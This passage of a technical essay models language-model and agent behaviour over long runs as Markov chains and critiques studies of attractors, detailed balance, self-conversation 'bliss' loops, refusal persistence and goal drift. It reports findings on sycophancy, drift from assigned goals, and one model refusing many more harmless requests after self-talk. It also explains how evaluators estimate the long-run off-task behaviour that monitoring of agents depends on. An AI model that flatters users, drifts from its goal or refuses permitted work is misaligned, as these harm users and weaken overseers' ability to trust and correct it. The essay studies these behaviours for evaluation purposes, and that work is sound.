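Zekri and colleagues' bound has the same weakness. If K is 100,000 and ε is one in a million, the bound falls to 0.01 only after about 2.3 million full windows, or 2.3 × 10^11 tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens per second would need more than 70 years to write them.

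One in a million is also far too high a value for ε. From any starting window, the probabilities of reaching each of the T^K full windows add up to 1, so the smallest cannot exceed T^(−K). With a vocabulary of 100,000, ε is at most 10^(−500,000), and the bound requires about 10^500,005 tokens.

The bound can be far larger than the actual mixing time, so it does not show that real models mix slowly. For a model that ignores its context and picks every token uniformly at random, ε is exactly T^(−K), and the bound is again about 10^500,005 tokens. But this chain reaches its stationary distribution exactly after 100,000 tokens, when everything in the window is new and random, so the bound is too large by a factor of about 10^500,000.

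A value of 0.01 would not be much use either, because the bound applies to the probability of one particular window, and almost every window has a probability far below 0.01 under any distribution. Two distributions can therefore be completely different and still be within 0.01 of each other for every window. To estimate the share of time an agent spends off task, an operator has to sum the probabilities of an enormous number of windows, and the small differences can add up to a large error.

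The theorem implies that a model that samples from its whole vocabulary has no absorbing text. Given unlimited time, it leaves every loop and writes every text that fits in its window. This is true of both well-trained and badly trained models, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

Real agents also break the theorem's assumptions, in at least three ways.

**Truncated sampling.** Many programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling. *Top-p sampling* with p = 0.9 keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If a model is in a loop where the token that continues the loop always has a probability of 95%, ordinary sampling breaks the loop after about 20 tokens on average. Top-p sampling keeps only that token, so the loop never ends. BERT's row of periods would also become permanent, because BERT gave every period a probability of at least 99.7%.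 With truncated sampling, a chain can have several stationary distributions, and the prompt then influences which one applies.

*Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, is the extreme case. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence, showing them only the latest version. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." Because this cycle is fixed, the probability of each sentence at a given step never converges.

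A model ends its answer with a stop token, and the program then stops sampling. The Markov chain in the theorem treats this token like any other and continues generating text. In an agent, the text after the stop token comes from a tool or a user, not from the model. The resulting process may well have a stationary distribution, but it differs from the one in the theorem.

An agent's state has to include its files as well as its window, but including them undermines the proof because some states may then be unreachable from others. For example, a model can write any text into its own window, but it cannot restore a deleted database by writing about it.

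### Whole answers as states

Song and colleagues avoided the problem of size by treating each complete answer as a single state. In their main puzzle, each letter is worth its position in the alphabet, and the letters of a word must add up to 100, as in ATTITUDE. The model receives one such word and must reply with another, which becomes the next state. Since the model is given the instructions and the current word but no earlier words, the process has the Markov property by design.

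In 20,000 generations each, GPT-5 nano produced 645 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5. Gemini mostly alternated between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE. Claude tended to stay at ATTITUDE. When given that word, Claude repeated it or gave an invalid answer in 3,480 of 3,542 attempts.

To check that this did not depend on the starting words, Song and colleagues ran 100 chains of ten steps for each of these two models, starting from common words, rare words and meaningless strings. Gemini reached ATTITUDE in 99 chains, usually at the first step, and Claude reached it in 89. ATTITUDE is thus part of a simple attractor, a set of behaviors that runs from many starting points reach and then stay in. (Conversations between models can have attractors too.)

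GPT-5 nano explored far more widely. Of its 645 words, 630 could be reached from one another through moves that Song and colleagues observed, so the measured chain restricted to those 630 has exactly one stationary distribution. The other 15 words each appeared once, and the experiment never used them as starting points, so nobody knows whether they lead back to the rest.

### Detailed balance

In any stationary distribution, the total flow into each state equals the total flow out of it. *Detailed balance* is a stricter condition, which requires the flows between every two states to be equal in both directions. If P(g|f) is the chance of moving from state f to state g in one step, and π(f) is the long-run share of f, the condition is

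π(f) × P(g|f) = π(g) × P(f|g).

Dividing both sides gives

π(g)/π(f) = P(g|f)/P(f|g).

This would be very useful for an evaluator, who could estimate long-run behavior without observing a long run. If an agent moves from f to g with a chance of 0.02 and back with a chance of 0.001, g is twenty times as common as f in the long run. To measure this ratio, the evaluator can start the agent 10,000 times in each state and let it take one step each time. That should yield about 200 moves from f to g and 10 back. With only 10 return moves, the ratio is uncertain by about a third.

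An evaluator can also multiply the ratios. If a third state h is five times as common as g, it is 100 times as common as f, even if the agent never moves directly between f and h. In principle, a series of short tests could link a common working state to a rare and harmful one.

A two-state chain always satisfies detailed balance. The on-task/off-task agent, for example, is off task a/b = 10 times as often as on task. With three states, the condition can fail. Suppose an agent moves from A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.2 each, and in the reverse directions with probability 0.1 each. By symmetry, it spends a third of its time in each state. But detailed balance would require B to be twice as common as A, C twice as common as B, and A twice as common as C, which is impossible because A would have to be eight times as common as itself.

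The contradiction leads to a test for detailed balance. Suppose every move in a chain can also happen in reverse. Then detailed balance holds exactly when, for every loop of states, multiplying the transition probabilities around the loop gives the same result in both directions.

Agents may fail this test because much of their work has a direction. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests and then reads the errors, rarely in the reverse order. Sagawa measured a similar asymmetry in texts by using GPT-2 and the larger Qwen3-4B-Base to compare the probability of a text with the probability of the same sentences in reverse order. The difference tended to be larger for texts whose events were causally linked. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result, because their states are whole answers rather than sentences in a story.

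### What Song and colleagues measured

If detailed balance holds, every state has a score V such that its long-run share is proportional to e^(−V), so common states have low scores. The logarithm of P(g|f)/P(f|g) equals V(f) − V(g). Song and colleagues estimated the scores by giving each observed move a penalty, larger when the move went to a state with a higher score, and choosing the scores that minimized the total penalty. They then compared the score differences with the measured ratios for pairs of states where they had seen moves in both directions.

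Their largest test used an agent that proposes formulas to fit a dataset, with each formula as a state. They recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas and found a correlation of 0.92. They also examined 620 loops of three formulas, and the products in the two directions agreed within measurement error.

A correlation is hard to judge alone because the scores come from the same data as the ratios, so Song and colleagues calculated two comparison values for each task. They got the lower one by shuffling the destinations of the observed moves, which destroys any detailed balance, and the upper one by simulating the same amount of data from a chain that satisfies detailed balance exactly.

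| Task | Pairs tested | Correlation | With shuffled moves | With exact detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words adding up to a multiple of 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
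| Random strings (GPT-5 nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are controls. In these, the model reads a meaningless string of numbers and predicts the next one, and a program uses the prediction to generate a new random string. Detailed balance fails in these controls, so the method does not detect it in every process. The result for the formula agent is close to the value for exact detailed balance. The result for words starting with S is well short of it, and the two tasks with 7 and 15 pairs are weak evidence for or against detailed balance.

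In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that they "statistically discover a detailed balance". In the revised version, from October 2026, they report evidence "consistent with a tendency toward detailed balance", which describes the table better.

### From measured pairs to a forecast

Most pairs could not be tested. For the formula agent, Song and colleagues saw moves in both directions for about 1,400 pairs and in only one direction for 18,935. They recorded fewer than seven moves per formula on average. Even with seven, a return move that has a 10% chance goes unseen almost half the time. They found the one-way pairs mostly compatible with the estimated scores, but a check with so few observations can't rule out much. When they kept only formulas with at least 50 recorded moves, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.82.

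The one-way pairs of states may matter most to an evaluator, because they include actions an agent cannot undo, such as publishing a password. If the chance of return is really zero, the evaluator cannot calculate a ratio, and it is more useful to estimate how long the agent takes to reach the second state.

Song and colleagues also left out steps on which the agent stayed in the same state. This makes the estimates more precise, but the scores then measure how often the agent enters a state rather than how much time it spends there. Suppose that g is twenty times as common as f when only moves are counted. If the agent, once in g, stays there on 99% of steps but always leaves f after one step, it spends 2,000 times as much of the run in g as in f. The omission most affects the states most likely to fill a long run, as the average-stay rule implies.

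The program around the model also affects how the agent behaves. The formula agent normally favors the formulas that fit best when it chooses what to show the model next. Song and colleagues had it choose almost uniformly so that they could observe more states. Their measurements therefore describe what the models propose, but not how much time the agent would spend in each state in normal use.

Voting changes the long-run shares too. Song and colleagues show that if the program accepts a new answer only when at least n of several samples agree on it, the ratio between two states' long-run shares is raised to roughly the nth power. With three votes out of five, the chances of moving from f to g and from g to f fall from 0.02 and 0.001 to about 0.00008 and 0.00000001, so g is nearly 8,000 times as common as f instead of twenty times. The agent is also about 250 times less likely to move from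 f to g at each step. Like a lower temperature, voting makes the common states more dominant and slows the approach to the stationary distribution.

Even a moderate departure from detailed balance can spoil a forecast that relies on several ratios. Sana and colleagues tested BERT and four similar models for detailed balance by changing two words in a text, in one order and then in the other. Under detailed balance, both orders give the same estimate of how common the new text is relative to the old one. In all five models, the two estimates typically differed by a factor of about two. If an evaluator links a common state to a rare one through ten ratios, and each is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the final estimate is wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

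A comparison by Song and colleagues gives a sense of the error in their word puzzle. They calculated the stationary distribution directly from GPT-5 nano's transition table and compared it with the scores. When averaged over groups of words, the two had a correlation of 0.97, but the fitted line had a slope of 1.3 on a logarithmic scale. A twentyfold difference by one method would therefore be about tenfold or fiftyfold by the other, depending on which method gave the twentyfold figure. Both methods used the same counts, so the comparison does not test either of them against a long run.

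Geng and colleagues tested a stationary distribution against later data. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 sentences 500 times each, using random sampling rather than greedy decoding. For most of these chains, they estimated transition probabilities from the first half, calculated the stationary distribution, and compared it with how often each sentence appeared in the second half. They treated sentences that had appeared fewer than five times as one state. The typical total variation distance was between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on the source of the sentences. Assuming that the second half would look like the first was more accurate, with distances of 0.25 to 0.33.

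The model saw only the latest version of the sentence, so missing history cannot explain this result. The chains had not settled, since about 70% were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps. An estimate of the stationary distribution cannot include states the chain has not yet visited, and even an accurate estimate may not describe the next few hundred steps.

Unlike the systems in all these experiments, working agents keep a history and act on an environment. Song and colleagues warn that detailed balance may fail when states involve "excessive tool calls and external environment interactions", so it needs to be checked for a coding or office agent before anyone assumes it.

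As a first check, an evaluator can choose three labels that an agent moves between in both directions, start the agent many times from each, and compare the product of the transition probabilities one way around the loop with the product the other way. With about 100 observed moves of each of the six kinds, the test can detect a mismatch of about 1.6-fold or more. With only ten of each, it would miss most mismatches smaller than about fivefold. The starting situations should come from different points in real runs, in case the labels don't form a Markov chain.

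## Models that rewrite their own text or talk to themselves

If a language model keeps rewriting its own text, or two copies of it talk to each other, nearly everything the model reads soon comes from a model. Any small preference it has then affects the text again at every step. Cognitive scientists had already studied this kind of process in people, called *iterated learning*, in which one person learns a language from another's speech and a third person then learns it from theirs. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved where such a chain ends up.

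### Why copying leads back to the prior

The learners in their model share a *prior*, the probability P(h) that they give to each possible language h before hearing any speech. Each learner hears some speech d from the previous one and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the *posterior*, the probability of each language given that speech:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) × P(h) / P(d).

Here P(d|h) is the chance that a speaker of h says d, and P(d) is the average of that chance over all languages, weighted by the prior. The learner then draws a language at random from the posterior and speaks it to the next learner.

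The sequence of languages is a Markov chain because each learner hears only the previous one. Its stationary distribution is the prior, which takes three steps to prove:

1. Suppose the speaker's language follows the prior. The chance that the learner hears d is then the sum of P(d|h) × P(h) over all languages, which is P(d).
2. The chance that the learner picks h is the sum of P(h|d) × P(d) over everything the learner could hear. By Bayes' rule, each term equals P(d|h) × P(h).
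3. For a given h, the values of P(d|h) add up to 1. The sum is therefore P(h), so the learner's language follows the prior too.

As long as every language can eventually lead to every other, the chain converges to the prior from any starting language. It also satisfies detailed balance, because the flow from g to h is the sum of P(g) × P(d|g) × P(d|h) × P(h) / P(d) over all d, and swapping g and h leaves this sum unchanged.

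Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the result with two languages, A and B, that agree about half of all objects. Suppose A has a prior probability of 60%, and each learner hears one remark about one object. The speaker gets the remark wrong 5% of the time.

| Remark | Chance from an A speaker | Chance from a B speaker | Chance that the learner picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in both languages | 50% | 50% | 60% |
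| Points to A | 47.5% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Points to B | 2.5% | 47.5% | 7% |

The rows add up to a 36% chance that a B speaker produces an A learner and a 24% chance that an A speaker produces a B learner. The long-run share of A is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.24), or 60%, which is the prior.

Clearer evidence makes the chain converge more slowly but does not change the long-run share of A, which stays at 60%. In this example the second eigenvalue is 0.40, so the first speaker's influence is almost gone after five learners. If the languages disagree about every object and speakers err only 0.1% of the time, the eigenvalue is 0.996 and that influence takes about 166 learners to halve.

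### Learners who pick the likeliest answer

If each learner picks the language with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling, a remark that fits both languages equally well always produces an A learner, because the prior favors A. A B speaker then produces an A learner 52.5% of the time, while an A speaker produces a B learner only 2.5% of the time. The long-run share of A rises from 60% to 95%.

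Griffiths and Kalish show that any prior for A between 50% and 95% gives the same share, so a preference of 51% is enough for learners to speak A 95% of the time in the long run. The exaggeration comes entirely from the ambiguous remarks. If the languages disagree about every object, learners who pick the most likely answer speak A half the time, which is less than the prior.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, give a larger example with 256 possible languages, each assigning one of four word classes to each of four meanings. Four of these languages are completely regular, with every meaning in the same class, and together they have a prior probability of 2.3%. When learners pick the most likely language after hearing ten examples, regular languages make up 58% of the languages spoken in the long run, and this rises to 84% when learners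 hear three examples.

A language model does not choose among a fixed list of hypotheses, so neither result applies to it exactly. But a model sampled at a temperature of 1 resembles the first kind of learner, and one sampled at a low temperature resembles the second. Both results suggest that a preference too weak to notice in single answers can determine what a long chain produces.

### Repeated paraphrasing

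In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row, giving the model only the latest version each time. In each round, the model produced ten candidates and the program kept the most probable one, so this loop resembles the learners who pick the most likely answer.

A sentence can be paraphrased in many ways, but the models soon began alternating between two similar wordings. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard to prevent" something, then that it "acts as a protection to stop" it, and then returned to the first wording.

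To measure the two-round cycle, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. Their score is 1 minus the average edit distance, where a distance of 0 means identical texts. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A paragraph and its direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68, equivalent to a score of 0.32. A text that had stopped changing would score 1, so a high score alone does not prove a cycle. The better evidence is that versions an even number of rounds apart were more alike than versions an odd number apart.

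The task encourages cycles because the model has to change the current wording, and if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version, so that the new one had to differ from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

The two-step cycle was hard to break. It persisted when each round used one of four prompts chosen at random, and when the rounds alternated among four models, so different models must share some preferred wordings. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the cycle remained until the output became nonsense. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Keeping a random candidate instead of the most probable one also weakened the cycle, as the comparison between the two kinds of learner would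 suggest.

### Why a cycle never converges

Gemini's alternation between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE in the word puzzle was the same kind of cycle. If a model switches at every step, both switching probabilities are 1, so the second eigenvalue is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The gap between the current probability of being in a state and that state's long-run share then changes sign at every step but never shrinks. The long-run shares still exist, and they appear quickly because the model spends half of any even number of steps in each state.

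In real paraphrase cycles, the model doesn't switch every time. If it switches with probability 0.98, the eigenvalue is −0.96. The eigenvalue's absolute value determines how fast the influence of the start fades, so that influence halves about every 17 steps.

An evaluator who inspects every tenth step of a run that alternates perfectly between two states sees only one of them and would wrongly conclude that the run is always in that state. Inspecting at random times avoids this problem.

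### Two copies in conversation

When two copies of a model talk, both can usually read the whole conversation, so the latest message is no longer the full state. Anthropic described such conversations in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety document released with the model. The copies had no task and could talk about anything. They typically moved from philosophical questions about consciousness to profuse thanks, and then to spiritual themes, emoji and near-silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had not trained the model to do this.

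Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, report that more than 90% of conversations followed this path. Other results in the system card, reprinted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, show how much the setup matters. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically after the gratitude but before the spiritual stage. Ending the conversation is an absorbing state, so conversations that ended early could not go on to the spiritual stage.

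In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions entered the pattern within 50 turns, according to the card as Nautilus reproduced it. If every turn carried the same risk, that risk would be about 0.28%, and 75% of interactions would enter the pattern within 500 turns. If only certain tasks lead to the pattern, the share could stay near 13% however long the interactions last. Only longer tests could distinguish these two possibilities.

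*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) looked for the pattern in seven models, most of them newer than Opus 4. Each model had five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself. The prompt told both copies that they were AI agents with complete freedom to explore any topic, and the opening message was "Hello!" Another model then sorted the conversation into six phases, and the last two counted as spiritual bliss.

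Four of the seven models reached these phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In one conversation, the two copies of Gemini ended by sending each other only the word "Presence" in brackets. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases.

Conversations could become repetitive without entering the bliss phases. One pair of Grok copies invented a lawsuit about a flood and began message after message with "Let's stay inside the flood docket". An evaluator who looks only for spiritual language would miss a loop like this.

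Anthropic's later tests also show that the most common topic changes from model to model. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of these tests, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4, at about 72% of conversations, and for Opus 4, at about 35%. For Opus 4.6, the most common topic was performativity, at about 46%, and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, at about 50%. An operator therefore can't assume a new version will end up on the same topic as the old one.

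Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to an image generator repeatedly copying its own pictures. Ko and Geiping summarize this explanation as small biases being amplified, with each copy of the model returning a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. The learners who pick the most likely answer show that such amplification is possible, but nobody has measured the transition probabilities that would confirm it in these conversations.

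### When two different models talk

Ko and Geiping also paired different models in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as free college and the death penalty. One model supported a position and the other opposed it. They converted each response into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar content or style have similar embeddings. They then subtracted the average embedding for each topic to remove the topic's effect.

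Ko and Geiping first had each model debate itself and tested whether its final responses formed a distinct group. Their separation score is the average squared distance from a model's final responses to those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final responses. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, all above 1, which they treat as a sign of separation.

But this score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance between points in two groups equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centers. Dividing by the first spread therefore always gives at least 1, and two groups with identical endpoints would score 2. A stricter version, which measures distances from the model's center, is below 1 for four of the eight models. For those four, the nearest other model's endpoints were, on average, closer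 to the model's center than its own endpoints were.

Other results give better, though modest, evidence that models have their own endpoints. When Ko and Geiping repeated debates with three random seeds, they ended in similar places, and endpoints still separated by model when neither speaker had a side to defend. A standard measure of grouping, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.066 for endpoints grouped by model and −0.032 for endpoints grouped by topic. The first value is too large to be chance, but the models' endpoints still overlap heavily. For five of the eight models, responses to different topics were also more spread out at the end than at the start, whereas an attractor should bring them closer together.

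Ko and Geiping paired different models and measured how far each moved from its own usual endpoint toward its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, although it took part in only one of the 17 pairings. GPT-4o mini moved 0.51 more than Haiku when the two were paired. Overall, the two speakers' endpoints were 24% closer together than when each model debated itself.

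Some of this movement would appear even if the models had no influence on each other. If both models' endpoints were random draws from the same broad distribution, a new endpoint would be, on average, about halfway between the first model's old endpoint and the second's, and the measured pull would be about 0.5. The difference between the two partners is more informative, although a model whose endpoints vary more from run to run will look easier to move. This effect probably does not explain Haiku's lead over GPT-4o mini, because Haiku's endpoints varied more across topics.

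The theory also predicts unequal pull when learners have different priors. Suppose two learners in the two-language example take turns, one with a prior of 40% for A and the other with 99%. In a chain of learners with the same prior, each would speak A at the rate of its prior. Together, the first speaks A 63% of the time and the second 96%. The first moves by 23 percentage points and the second by only 3, because a single remark rarely changes the mind of a learner with a strong prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a paper on language change, cites modeling by Navarro and colleagues with a similar result, which it sums up as "extremists win". In larger populations of agents, other factors also matter, such as who talks to whom.

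### What the endpoints say about behavior

Models can behave differently even when their responses have similar embeddings. When two copies of Grok 4.1 debated each other, their responses became similar in embedding space while their positions stayed far apart. An evaluator who relied on the embeddings alone could mistake that similarity for agreement.

Ko and Geiping therefore had another model score the responses for traits such as agreement and flattery. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and its partners began to do so too. Anthropic also found that the conversation itself was Haiku's most common topic, so the tendency probably comes from the model rather than from one experiment. Across all debates, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, on a scale from −1 to 1. Many speakers told to oppose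 each other became more agreeable. This may matter more than spiritual language to an operator who uses one model to criticize another's work.

### How long the pattern lasts

Twenty turns can show where a conversation is heading, but not whether it will stay there. The 60-message conversations give a little more evidence. Four models ran a total of 20 conversations, each of which spent roughly its last 30 messages in the bliss phases, for about 600 messages in all. If no conversation left those phases, the exit rate is probably below 0.5% per message, because at that rate the chance of seeing no exits would be only 5%. The average stay would then be at least 200 messages. These data can't distinguish an average stay of 200 messages from a permanent one.

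The same pattern can be absent from short chats and dominate long ones. If a conversation enters it at message 30 and never leaves, the pattern takes up none of a 20-message chat, half of a 60-message chat and 97% of a 1,000-message chat. Most ordinary chats are short, and a person can end the pattern at any time by asking a new question.

A different opening message can also prevent the bliss phases. Lopez-Sola and colleagues began three DeepSeek conversations with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!", without changing the prompt. None of the three reached them, whereas all five that began with "Hello!" did. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the starting point can still matter after 60 messages. Either the chain mixes slowly or it has more than one region it does not leave.

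Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave models new tasks with the finished conversation still in the context. Six models answered survey questions, so a new request was enough to interrupt the pattern. Haiku declined all 42 questions of one survey, although it answered them all without the conversation. On a test of harmful requests, all five models that had room to improve gave a larger share of safe responses after talking to themselves. DeepSeek also became safer after the arithmetic conversations, so spiritual content can't be the whole reason. But Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests as before. A new task can therefore end the pattern without erasing its effects, and a test that starts with an empty context would miss them.

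## Refusal, sycophancy and goal-keeping over many turns

The self-talk experiments tracked a topic or a tone. Operators more often care about specific behaviors, such as whether an agent still refuses dangerous requests, corrects a user who is wrong, and pursues its assigned goal. Labeling each turn by whether it shows one such behavior makes the conversation a sequence of two states, so the formulas for the on-task/off-task agent apply.

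### Refusal as a two-state chain

*Old Habits Die Hard* fits chains of this kind to conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers ordered each dataset so that each question was followed by the most similar unused one. In each conversation, they asked 20 consecutive questions one at a time, keeping the earlier turns in the context. They ran 100 conversations for each model and dataset.

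One dataset, SORRY-Bench, consists of unsafe requests. Averaged over the three models, a refusal followed a refusal 90% of the time, and an answer followed an answer 67% of the time. The entry rate for refusal is therefore 0.33 and the exit rate is 0.10, which gives

long-run refusal share = 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10) = 77%,

second eigenvalue = 1 − 0.33 − 0.10 = 0.57.

Since 0.57^9 is about 0.006, less than 1% of the first turn's influence remains after nine turns. The models actually refused on 73% of turns, which is close to 77%, but this is a weak check because both figures come from the same conversations.

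Other datasets cover factual errors and *sycophancy*, going along with the user at the expense of accuracy. In one sycophancy test, the user gives a correct answer but says they are usually wrong, and a sycophantic model goes along with the self-doubt. In the other, the user claims expertise and gives a wrong answer.

| Behavior | Present after a turn with it | Absent after a turn without it | Long-run share | Second eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue, questions shuffled |
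|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 90% | 67% | 77% | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 89% | 70% | 73% | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Sycophancy, user right | 55% | 77% | 34% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong | 25% | 89% | 13% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Factual error (Natural Questions) | 74% | 38% | 70% | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Factual error (TriviaQA) | 44% | 68% | 36% | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Refusal persists the most. For factual errors, less than 2% of the first turn's influence remains after two turns.

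GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since replaced by newer models, gave similar results. Their eigenvalues were 0.23 and 0.40 for sycophancy when the user was right, and between −0.01 and 0.14 on the other three datasets. The researchers left out refusal for these two models because the companies' filters can also block a request.

### Persistence, or just similar questions?

A high eigenvalue does not prove that one refusal causes the next. Neighboring questions in these conversations are similar, so requests that the model would refuse anyway tend to come one after another.

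Pooling conversations on topics with different refusal rates can make a model's behavior look persistent even if its earlier answers have no influence on later ones. Suppose such a model refuses 95% of requests on the topics that make up three quarters of its conversations, and 20% on the rest. Counting transitions over all the conversations then gives staying rates of 90% for refusal and 68% for compliance, a refusal share of 76% and an eigenvalue of 0.58. These are almost identical to the SORRY-Bench figures.

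The shuffled conversations do not show whether history influences refusals. When the researchers put the questions in random order, the SORRY-Bench eigenvalue fell from 0.57 to 0.09, and they concluded that history has less influence when the topic keeps changing. But shuffling also separates similar questions, so the eigenvalue would fall even if history had no influence. The long-run refusal share implied by the staying rates barely changed, from 77% to 73%, so sorting the questions affected how refusals cluster much more than how many there were.

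The paper's test of longer histories gives some evidence that pooling is not the whole explanation. In a true two-state chain, the turn before last has no influence of its own. In the example with two kinds of topic, the turn before last changes the chance that a refusal follows a refusal by 0.39, compared with 0.58 for the latest turn alone. The measured influence of earlier turns was small but not zero (see the first section), so the real behavior seems to lie between these two cases.

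A more direct control holds the question fixed and compares the model's answers after different preceding turns. The researchers ran it only on Llama-3.1-8B, starting from 200 questions per dataset and keeping those for which the last step had sometimes shown the behavior and sometimes not. The two staying rates added up to between 1.03 and 1.20, giving eigenvalues of 0.03 to 0.20. For SORRY-Bench the eigenvalue was 0.17, less than a third of the three-model average in the main experiment. If 0.17 is the true effect of history, that effect falls below 1% within three turns. The selected questions may not be typical, but selecting for mixed results should make any effect of history easier to find, since history can't change the answer to a request that the model always refuses.

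The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a long run. If each refusal makes the next more likely, the first turn stops affecting the refusal rate within about ten turns, and a 20-turn test is long enough. If the topic causes the clustering, the refusal rate depends on the agent's current task, which may last for days. An evaluator can tell the explanations apart by comparing the first and twentieth turns of the same conversation. After a refusal on turn 1, the chance of a refusal on turn 20 is 77% in the SORRY-Bench chain and 90% in the example with two kinds of topic.

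### Does drift level off?

A two-state chain levels off by construction, because its transition probabilities never change. Whether a real model's drift also levels off has to be tested, and Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that it does.

The study measured drift as the *KL divergence* between the tested model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, with both models reading the same conversation. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In one task, the model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. It lasted eight turns, with reminders of the original rules at turns 3 and 6. In the other task, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, for about ten turns.

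Dongre and colleagues describe the divergence D with the recurrence

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t),

where g is a systematic pull that depends on the current divergence, η is random noise of size at most ε, and δ is the effect of any reminder. If g is negative when D is high and positive when D is low, the divergence fluctuates around an equilibrium. To look for one, they fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next:

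ΔD = a + b·D.

When b is negative, the expected change in D is zero at D = −a/b, which the paper treats as the equilibrium. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was 20.4. With reminders, it was 17.6.

| Model | Slope b | Equilibrium | Slope b with reminders | Equilibrium with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
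| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

A negative slope is poor evidence of a pull toward equilibrium, because pure noise also produces one. If the divergence on each turn is an independent random draw with average m, the expected change from the current value D is m − D. The slope b is then −1, and the estimated equilibrium, −a/b, is just the average m. Four of the six slopes in the table are within 0.25 of −1.

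A process that followed the line behind the 17.6 figure would never settle at 17.6, because the line's slope of −2.44 makes the swings around the equilibrium keep growing. If one turn is 1 above the equilibrium, the next will be 1.44 below it and the one after that about 2.1 above it.

Dongre and colleagues also used very few data points. They almost certainly fitted each line to the seven changes between eight turns, because all six rank correlations in the paper are values that exactly seven points can produce. In a series that short, even a random walk, which has no equilibrium, usually gives a negative slope.

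They also state a bound on the distance from the equilibrium D*:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t·|D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and δ̄ is the average effect of the reminders. This can't be right when the reminders outweigh the noise. With ε = 1, δ̄ = 2, λ = 0.5 and a starting distance of 4, the right side is −1 at turn 2, but a distance can't be negative. The mistake is to measure the distance from the old equilibrium. In a linear version of the model, a steady reminder effect δ̄ moves the equilibrium down by δ̄/(1 − λ), and the noise then keeps D within about ε/(1 − λ) of the new one. Reminders of any strength lower the level, so they don't have to outweigh the noise as the paper suggests.

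The data show that divergence did not grow rapidly within eight to ten turns, but they provide little evidence about slow growth. For Llama-3.1-70B, the noise had a standard deviation of about 4.3, so a trend estimated from eight turns has a standard error of about 0.66 per turn. A rise of 1 per turn could easily go undetected, and it would double the divergence within 15 turns.

The case for reminders is somewhat stronger. In the customer task, they lowered the average divergence of three models by 6% to 12%. Another model rated, on a five-point scale, how well the responses fitted the customer's goal, and its average scores rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 with reminders.

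### Goal drift in a trading simulation

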